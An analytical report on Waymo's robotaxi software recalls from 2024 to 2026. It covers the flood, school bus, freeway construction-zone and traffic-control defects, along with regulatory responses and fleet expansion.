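If robotaxis encounter one dangerously flooded road every 50 million miles and each car drives 1,333 miles a week, a fleet of 444 cars would cover about 31 million miles a year and encounter such a flood about once every 20 months. A fleet of 3,791 cars would cover about 263 million miles a year and encounter about five.

If the company then moves a tenth of its driving to places where such floods are ten times as common, the average rate per mile rises by a factor of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. The same 3,791 cars would encounter ten floods a year, about sixteen times as many as when the fleet had 444 cars, without any change to the software. If the engineers had meanwhile halved the chance that a car drives into the water, accidents would still have increased about eightfold.

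The flood rates are invented, but a tenth is a reasonable share for Texas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city for September: over 300 cars in Austin, about 100 in Dallas, over 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio. Together, these four cities had roughly one in eight of Waymo's cars. The San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had over 2,600, about 70% of the fleet.

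This expansion is likely to bring the fleet's first flood accident sooner, but it does not make a given ride more dangerous, because the number of cars Waymo runs in Houston does not change the risk to a passenger in Phoenix.

### Whether Waymo expanded too fast

Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) called the company's expansion plan "aggressive". Electrek admired the May announcement but thought the biggest question was whether Waymo could keep up the pace without harming its safety record.

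The critics can point to Waymo's limited local experience. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, with San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Orlando to follow within weeks, and called this step "routine". The first invited passengers in San Antonio rode about three months later, so April 2026 was the cars' first spring there without a human at the wheel. Waymo had also said publicly that it was ready for rain. *Ready to Ride* listed "sudden downpours" among the conditions its technology handles, and five days before the San Antonio flood, Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) mentioned preparing for "tropical downpours".

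More local testing might not have helped much. Waymo had carried passengers in Austin, in the same part of Texas, for more than a year without fixing the defect, and few test programs would happen to encounter deep water on a 40 mph road. Staged floods might reveal such a fault better than another season of ordinary driving.

Waymo's main defense is its crash record, which it cites in its launch announcements. Its latest figures, published on 24 September, cover over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault. Compared with benchmarks for human drivers, Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

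The 82% reduction means 841 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 crashes over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with about 185, or 0.7 per million miles, for Waymo's cars. Modest errors in the benchmark could not explain a gap this wide, although Waymo did the analysis itself. The comparison may overstate Waymo's advantage if the human figures include crashes in storms during which Waymo keeps its cars parked.

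Waymo's advantage in serious crashes has widened as the fleet has grown, from tenfold over 127 million miles in the February announcement to twentyfold over 270 million miles in the September analysis. This is decent evidence that expansion did not make its ordinary driving worse. However, the September analysis covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and none of the six cities that opened in 2026, which a critic of the expansion would most want to check.

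The San Antonio accident could not have affected these figures, because it happened in an excluded city and hurt nobody. Even a much worse flood problem would barely change them. If ten more of Waymo's cars had driven into floods in the five cities and injured someone each time, its total would have risen from 185 to 195, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The serious-injury figure would change more, because it is based on fewer crashes. Most injury crashes happen in ordinary traffic and dominate the average, so a car can be much better than people at avoiding pedestrians and still be bad at judging a flooded road.

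The recall coincided with Waymo's expansion, but the timing does not show that expansion caused the defect. Expansion more plausibly exposed an existing weakness by sending more cars to places that flood. The recall covered systems in every city, produced as far back as March 2022, and Waymo has not said when the behavior first appeared in its software. A rushed release could have introduced it, but there is no evidence of one.

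Waymo's decision to expand its service in May is harder to defend, because by then it knew about the defect and had no final remedy. It expanded in Houston, Austin and Atlanta with only its restrictions as protection. The larger service area probably did not cause the accident on North Avenue in Atlanta a week later, because that street lies between Downtown and Buckhead, which Waymo had served since its Atlanta launch.

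Waiting would also have meant more injury crashes if Waymo's cars are as safe in Houston as in the five cities. Fifty cars would drive about 3.5 million miles a year there. If half of those miles replaced human driving and the other half were empty, the service would prevent about four injury crashes a year. This rough estimate suggests that a delay would be justified only if the flood risk were substantial. Waymo could have kept most of the safety benefit by expanding on slower streets and avoiding fast, flood-prone roads in all weather until it had a fix.

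### From May to December

Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to invited riders on 1 September. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported the Denver opening, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the new total at 14 cities. Las Vegas had raised the total to 15 by 20 October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). By the end of October, 13 of the 15 were open to anyone, while Denver and Las Vegas apparently still required an invitation. Waymo also added nearly 250 square miles across five cities in late October, but it withdrew its freeway rides nationwide in November.

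The fleet grew more slowly after the flood than before it. It went from 3,791 cars in April to 4,488 at the end of November, an average of about 95 more a month, compared with 130 a month over the previous winter. It is unclear whether caution, the supply of new vehicles or something else slowed its growth. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. To reach the first target, it would have had to add about 3,500 driverless cars in December.

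## Waymo's four earlier software recalls, 2024 and 2025

Waymo had recalled its software four times before the May 2026 flood recall, first in February 2024 and most recently in December 2025. The faults involved a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, gates and chains, and school buses. Each time, Waymo filed its report after the fix had reached every affected car. The flood recall was the first it filed without a finished remedy.

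### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck driver was improperly going straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

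Nobody was hurt, and the Waymos were going only slightly faster than the pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributed the collisions to a prediction error. A towed vehicle normally follows the track of the vehicle pulling it, but the pickup did not, because the wheels on its rearmost axle pointed to one side and kept it at a constant angle. Waymo did not say what the ADS had predicted instead. It might, for example, have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line and open a gap.

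Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it probably is. But two collisions within a few minutes were less of a coincidence than they would have been with human drivers, because both cars ran the same software and encountered the same scene. The first collision also doesn't seem to have changed how the second car drove.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days later. It began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. Waymo and the agency had four more discussions, the last on 7 February, and the Safety Board decided that day to file a report covering 444 cars. The company's own analysis had found the risk very low, but Waymo wrote that it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA", so the agency probably influenced the decision.

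(Waymo typed the date of the Safety Board's decision as "2/7/2023", ten months before the collisions. It must have meant 2024, since the decision follows the discussions of January and February 2024 in the chronology.)

The fix may have been narrow. In May 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed a video of a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree, though it is unclear whether this had the same cause as the problem the fix addressed.

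### A utility pole in an alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car had some damage and nobody was hurt. In a recall report published by NHTSA and covering 672 cars, Waymo explained that such a collision required several conditions at once. The pole had to be within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The automated driving system had to give the pole a low "damage score", and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

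Waymo did not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let a car brake hard for a concrete block but drive over a plastic bag. A low score for a utility pole is a serious error, but a correct map would have kept the car away from the pole anyway. Waymo therefore updated the software to improve the response to poles and updated the map to add the missing road edges.

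The utility pole fault resembles the flood defect more closely than the other three do. The ADS cannot score an object it has not detected, so the car had evidently detected the pole but scored the danger too low. The San Antonio car also detected its hazard and drove into it. The pole fault was easier to fix because nearly every utility pole is dangerous to hit, whereas the danger of a flooded lane depends on its depth, which the sensors usually cannot measure.

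Waymo finished updating the software on 3 June, and all the affected cars had the new map by 6 June. On 5 June, 15 days after the crash, the Safety Board decided to issue the recall. This was the quickest decision of the four, possibly because NHTSA was already investigating Waymo and had added the pole crash to its list within two days, citing a YouTube video.

### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

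NHTSA had opened that investigation on 13 May 2024 with *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which covered 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Ten days later the agency had a list of 31 incidents. It told Waymo that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Seven of the incidents were collisions with gates or chains, the earliest on 4 December 2022. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone.

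Waymo described this defect more loosely than the others. In the report NHTSA published, Waymo blamed either how the ADS detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. A car with the first problem might miss a thin chain across a driveway, while one with the second might detect a gate but wrongly expect it to open.

Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its investigation. It started deploying the remedy on 7 November 2024 and had it in every car by 26 December. It claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last collision happened during the rollout, so that car may have had the old or the new software.

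The Safety Board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, 879 days after the first collision. Counting from that collision exaggerates the delay, because one collision with a gate rarely reveals a defect, and Waymo has not said when it noticed a pattern. But the decision also came 353 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and 126 days after the fix had reached the whole fleet, so none of the 1,212 cars covered by the recall was still running the old software. In the meantime, Waymo and the agency had been discussing how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles.

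NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The agency cited the recalls over the utility pole and the gates, along with its own analysis of the data. Those two recalls correspond to only about eight of the 31 incidents on NHTSA's list. The rest included cars that drove in opposing lanes or into construction zones. Waymo issued a recall over freeway construction zones in June 2026.

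### Why the cars moved off beside stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too early.

The problem was caused by a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The change was part of a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September.

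With the new release, a car would yield to a school bus, then drive on to clear the way because the software had wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo has not said what the new method predicted. The method may have predicted that the bus would pull away sooner than it did, since a car can hardly block a bus that isn't about to move.

Engineers who tested the new prediction method by itself could easily have missed this. The method may even have been more accurate on average. The problem came from combining it with a rule that let the duty to keep out of the way override the duty to wait for a school bus. Waymo's fix changed that priority. This should be more reliable than correcting the predictions alone, because a car that makes the same wrong prediction again should now stay where it is.

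Of the five recalls up to and including the flood recall, this is the only one that Waymo traced to a particular update. Because Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks, a new fault can spread just as quickly, and this one was in 3,067 cars.

Waymo limited the school bus recall to software from 20 August 2025 onwards, but the flood recall goes back to 17 March 2022, as do the recalls over the pickup, the pole and the gates. This is slight evidence that the flood problem was an old weakness rather than the result of a recent update, though Waymo had only four days to look into it before its Safety Board decided.

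### From the first violation to the recall

The incident that drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

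The first event in Waymo's chronology is also dated 22 September, but in that account the car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo wrote that it found this event through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and described a car that initially stopped. These may be two accounts of one event or two events on the same day. If they are the same event, Waymo's account omits the most dangerous part, the drive around the front of the bus.

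| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known event |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
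| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions |
| 5 December | Waymo announces the recall |
| 10 December | Date on Waymo's report |

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, issued for events between 25 September and 14 November. It reported no collisions. Its chronology does not mention NHTSA's investigation, although its earlier report on the gates began with an NHTSA investigation.

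The Austin Independent School District had documented 19 violations by 20 November. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district said five of them came after Waymo told it in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo only started the rollout that day. The five violations are therefore weak evidence against the fix, since some or all of the cars may not yet have had it. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling.

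Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's letter. She asked whether Waymo had fixed the software and, if so, whether it planned "to file a recall for the fix". Informal pressure like this is behind many "voluntary" recalls.

The Safety Board decided on the recall the day before NHTSA sent its formal questions, so the questions had less influence on the decision than press reports might suggest. NHTSA sent them two days before Waymo's announcement, according to Shepardson (2025) in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. Waymo told reporters that the fixes it had finished by 17 November had meaningfully improved its cars' behavior. It believed they were sufficient and still would not suspend service during school travel times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus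 passing* (2025).

Waymo took 33 days from ordering the update to deciding on the recall. It spent part of that time comparing the risk with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, which is somewhat relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable. But the case for reporting in early November was strong, because Waymo already knew the cause and had judged the fault too urgent for its normal release schedule.

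### Violations after the fix

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more violations in about eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, down from the average of 1.5 a week that the district had reported in November. School closures for Thanksgiving and Christmas account for part of the drop. If the holidays took up three of the eight weeks, Waymo's cars were still committing about one violation per week of school.

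One of these violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

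The ADS stopped correctly, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car drove past the bus only after an agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The November update could not have prevented this if it only kept the software from taking into account whether the car was blocking the bus.

Four human drivers had passed the bus when the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. The other traffic may have misled the agent, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The episode supports Waymo's point that people often break this law. It also exposes a weakness in remote assistance, because the car relied on a single answer when a mistake could endanger a child. A safer design would keep the car waiting whenever its sensors suggest the signals might be active, whatever the agent replies.

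In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to explain how the ADS or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The request covered every kind of illegal passing, whereas Waymo's recall covered only cars that set off again too early, so a car could pass a bus illegally without having the defect that Waymo had reported.

### The recall query of November 2026

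On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the recall. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Waymo may have retired some cars.

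Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept confidential both its total number of incidents and the number that came from Waymo. The public figures don't explain how most of the incidents could have come after the fix. Claims Journal gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure is a year old. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January, but at most ten of those could have come after the fix. So NHTSA must have counted incidents from other places, later months or Waymo's own records.

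The fix could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event and almost a year before the query. If, hypothetically, there were 20 violations in those eight weeks and 25 in the next 35 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70%. The real comparison could be worse for Waymo, since NHTSA had asked for incidents going back three years.

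However, even a large reduction in violations may not be enough. The remedy was supposed to keep the cars stopped, and school bus stops are common, clearly marked situations where a mistake could kill a child. If the later violations happened because cars were still moving off to avoid blocking a bus, the remedy failed. If they happened because remote agents gave wrong answers, Waymo may have fixed the defect it reported but left another in place. NHTSA could then press for a new or wider recall.

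Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is mildly encouraging because the period includes the end of one school year and the start of the next. But not every violation leads to a citation, and the statement suggests that citations continued for about four months after the November fix.

Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. If the agency meets its eight-month target, it will finish this query by early July 2027. It is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

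### How the flood recall differs

The table compares the four recalls with the one over the flood, which Waymo reported in the document that NHTSA published in May 2026.

| Recall | Cars | First known event | Days to the Safety Board's decision | Remedy when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 24E013 | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 58 | Complete since 12 January 2024 |
| Utility pole, 24E049 | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 15 | Complete since 6 June 2024 |
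| Gates and chains, 25E034 | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 879 | Complete since 26 December 2024 |
| School buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 71 | Complete since 17 November 2025, by Waymo's account |
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 4 | Interim restrictions only |

The day counts are an imperfect measure of how quickly Waymo acted, because they start at the first event in each chronology and Waymo decides how far back most of its chronologies go. The flood recall's count would be 20 days instead of four if it began on 4 April, when high water stranded a car in San Antonio. In the school bus case, Waymo had already finished its fix 15 days before the Safety Board decided on a recall.

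In the four earlier recalls, Waymo repaired the cars before filing the report, so the public learned about each defect after Waymo had, by its own account, removed it. In three of the reports, Waymo wrote that it was filing to fulfill notification or reporting obligations, which is a fair description when no car still has the recalled software. In the flood case, Waymo decided on a recall within days, and the public learned about the defect while the cars still had it.

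The flood recall therefore gave a better warning than the earlier recalls but a worse repair. Waymo had little choice about the repair because its engineers could not produce a quick software fix. It could have waited to file its report until the remedy was ready, as it had before, but then it might still not have filed by December 2026, since there is no public sign of a final remedy.

NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) records that Waymo had repaired every car more than four months before the letter. In its letter about the flood recall, NHTSA instead demanded an amended report describing the remedy.

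Waymo may have filed some of the earlier reports slightly late. The published report on the pickup is dated two working days after the five-day deadline, and the one on the school buses is dated one working day after it, but those could be the dates of revised versions. The report on gates is also dated two working days late, and a revision is less likely to explain that date because NHTSA's letter gives the same one. The delays were too short to have mattered for safety, and the cars already had the fixes.

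Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes about self-driving car safety, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, only for more problems to appear. He asks why Waymo did not turn the quick fixes into recalls from the start.

The school bus case supports him on both points, since the violations continued and Waymo waited a month to decide on a recall. The flood case supports only the first. Waymo's restrictions did not keep a car out of deep water in Atlanta, but the company had decided on a recall four days after imposing them, well before that flood. An early report doesn't make a quick fix work, but it gives regulators and cities a chance to ask questions before the next failure.

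### Counting Waymo's recalls

Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones was its sixth, after the four from 2024 and 2025 and the May flood recall, though some press reports called it the fourth. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists all five earlier recalls. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) called it the second in just over a month, which is right if the month starts with NHTSA's announcement of the flood recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo filed two more in November. Those brought the total to eight.

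## The 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes and police signals

On 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee also began reviewing six cases in which its cars had driven into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo put precautions in place. By the end of November, the freeway problem had led to two recalls, two suspensions and a ban in California.

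### Thirteen cars in construction zones

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognize signs for closed ramps and drove past them. The construction was planned, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept the cars away without relying on their sensors. Waymo's precautions included better awareness of freeway closures. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the interim restrictions applied only to Phoenix.

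On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said the ADS may have failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo did not name those hazards, but merging traffic is a plausible one. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, described it as "freaking out" near a lane merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). A car that swerves through a row of cones to avoid a merging truck endangers the people working behind the cones.

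None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a May ride in San Francisco in which a Waymo sped through a construction zone with a couple on board while police pursued it.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, so several cars may have made the same mistake at the same place, as two Waymos did with the towed pickup in 2023. Waymo has not said whether each day's cars entered the same construction zone. If they did, and Waymo had closed the road to its fleet after the first entry each day, there might have been three entries instead of 13.

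The committee met again on 19 May, two days before Reuters reported the suspension, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo could find and fix the causes.

### The June report and its July revision

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. That was 58 days after the first Phoenix entry and 21 days after the Bay Area entries, compared with four days for the flood. The recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems, all of them in cars that could drive on freeways without a human. (The number is easy to confuse with the 3,791 systems in the flood recall.)

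Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed. In the version of its report dated 17 June, which NHTSA published, Waymo said it planned to add "operational protocols" and improve the software to help the cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. It promised to update the report once it had deployed a remedy.

The earlier version of the report is dated 17 June, but according to the amended report of 2 July, the rollout had begun on 16 June. Waymo had probably written the earlier text by 12 June, NHTSA's date for the report, and left it unchanged.

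According to the amended report, also published by NHTSA, the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better and gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. It slows the car when the ADS detects that the car may be in one, and it improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote assistance do more for a car that enters one.

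Slowing down is part of the remedy here, but it was part of the defect in the flood recall because slowing down in a flood helps only if the car then stops. In a construction zone, a lower speed gives workers more time to get out of the way and makes any collision less severe. A car has about 85% less kinetic energy at 25 mph than at 65 mph.

In June, Waymo wrote in the report that new cars "operate using the latest scope of operation". In July, it changed this to "receive the latest software release", reflecting the change from a restriction to a repair.

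Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last driverless car received the new software, presumably starting with cars that already had it. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart as news on 29 July. A day later, Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), which the station labels as AI-assisted, reported that freeway driving had resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after a two-month pause. Waymo may have run the cars empty or with employees in June and let the public back on the freeways a month later.

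### More closed lanes in the autumn

Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers, citing documents from the later recall. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

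It is unclear whether each of the eight events involved several cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, counted three Waymos in a single closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The three cars in Waymo's recall appear to be separate from these, because Waymo placed them after the update of 6 November.

The June remedy was supposed to handle construction zones, and it had reached every affected car more than three months before these events. The cars of 9 November and the ones near Burlingame still drove into lanes closed for construction. Waymo could argue that closed lanes are a broader category than construction zones, since police also close lanes after crashes, but that argument does not apply to these cars.

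The public counts don't suggest a large improvement either. Waymo started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and it listed 13 events in the roughly six months before the May suspension. It listed 11 in the four and a half months after freeway driving began to resume. Both periods averaged slightly more than two events a month.

This comparison is rough because the fleet had grown by the autumn and Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. The spring count is also incomplete, because Waymo reported that its committee considered unspecified "other events". Still, if the June software had prevented nine out of ten entries, the second period should have had only one or two, unless freeway driving had increased several times over.

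### California's ban and the national suspension

On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers use traffic breaks to clear debris or to slow drivers before they reach a crash. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down.

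Five days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It does not cover surface streets, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

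The DMV announced the ban on Tuesday 17 November, almost a week after imposing it. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He pointed to similar incidents on 18 May, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV seems to have been more concerned about the repetition than about any single entry, because the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had made corrections.

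Waymo said the same day that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. Hogan dates this decision to Wednesday, but the Associated Press had already published Waymo's statement on Tuesday. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars were still using freeways in other states between 11 November and that announcement.

Waymo paused freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, says Waymo operates in 13 areas, while others say 15. The lower figure may leave out the two invitation-only cities, Denver and Las Vegas.

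Waymo described the problem much more mildly than the DMV did. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the entries on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo later described its November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

About two dozen entries in one year are hard to describe as "isolated". The lack of collisions is only weakly reassuring. If one entry in 20 led to a collision, there would still be a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. Entries on the same night at the same site would be even weaker evidence of safety, because the cars would have faced much the same conditions.

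"Standard steps" is more defensible, since Waymo had filed eight recalls in under three years. But Waymo filed the closed-lane recall eight days after the DMV imposed a state ban, which is not a standard step. The DMV's description fits the freeway evidence better, though it doesn't cover Waymo's driving on ordinary streets, where the company's crash record is strong.

### The two recalls of 19 November

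Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. Recall 26E086 concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal, and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall, which followed a collision, concerns manual traffic control, where police or other emergency workers direct traffic at an intersection by hand. Before the collision, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers writes that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the Waymo probably stopped as directed and started moving again when its view was blocked.

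A human driver who sees an officer signal to wait will usually keep waiting if a bus then passes in front of the officer. To do the same, an ADS has to remember the instruction and follow it until the officer gives a new one. The school bus defect was similar in that those cars also often stopped correctly and then set off too soon.

Waymo finished updating the software for manual traffic control on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It had also finished the updates for its four recalls from 2024 and 2025 before filing them. This recall's wording covers intersections, so the fix may not help with a traffic break on a freeway, where police give instructions by blocking the road.

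Press reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers puts each recall at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins puts the closed-lane recall at more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is almost certainly a mistake. NHTSA's papers give exactly that total for the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, and Waymo's fleet had grown since then.

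The best available figure for the closed-lane recall is therefore 4,488. The number is less certain for the recall over manual traffic control, because Rivers wrote only that each recall "appears" to cover the entire fleet.

### Closing a freeway and predicting a flood

In the three recalls that Waymo filed without a finished remedy, it first kept its cars away from the hazard.

| Recall | Systems | How Waymo kept its cars away | Remedy |
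|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | Limits on fast roads when and where floods are likely | No public sign of a final one |
| Construction zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | No driverless freeway driving | Software in every car by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway driving | Unfinished at the end of November |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488, according to Rivers | No restriction reported | Complete on 6 November, before filing |

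The method works much better for freeways than for floods. Waymo knows where every freeway is and can mark them all as off-limits on its maps. A car that obeys the map will then never enter a closed freeway lane, even if no one knew about the closure. A flood has no fixed boundary, so Waymo has to predict where it will be from the weather and the shape of the ground.

Waymo's April freeway precautions were more like its flood restrictions, because they depended on knowing about closures in advance. They did not keep its cars out of closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May, and the flood restrictions did not keep a car out of the water in Atlanta two days later. Waymo then stopped freeway driving altogether, but avoiding every road that might flood would have meant closing much of its service. The closest it came to that was in San Antonio, where it carried no passengers for about five months.

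A total freeway ban also disrupts riders less than a pause in a city's service. Riders can still take a Waymo across Los Angeles without the freeway, though more slowly, whereas a pause forces them to find another ride. But the freeway ban slows many trips every day, while the flood restrictions have little effect in dry weather. Waymo may therefore feel more commercial pressure to finish a freeway remedy than a flood remedy.

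Engineers can also test a remedy for closed freeway lanes more easily than one for flooded roads, because deep water on a fast road is rare and hard to stage. Road crews close lanes so often that a specialist can drive a test car past real closures on most nights, and Waymo can set out its own cones on a closed course.

These advantages helped Waymo produce a freeway remedy within weeks, in June, but they did not ensure that it worked. The autumn entries are also a reason for caution about any flood remedy. If a defect involving cones and signs persisted after a software fix, a fix for muddy water of unknown depth will need at least as much testing, and a few dry months without an accident would not be evidence that it worked.

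### Getting back on California's freeways

California's ban will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problems that led to the ban. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timeline for its review.

In California, Waymo must now convince the regulator first, which is a stricter test than it faced in June. It resumed freeway driving then without needing NHTSA's approval, and described the finished remedy to the agency a week later.

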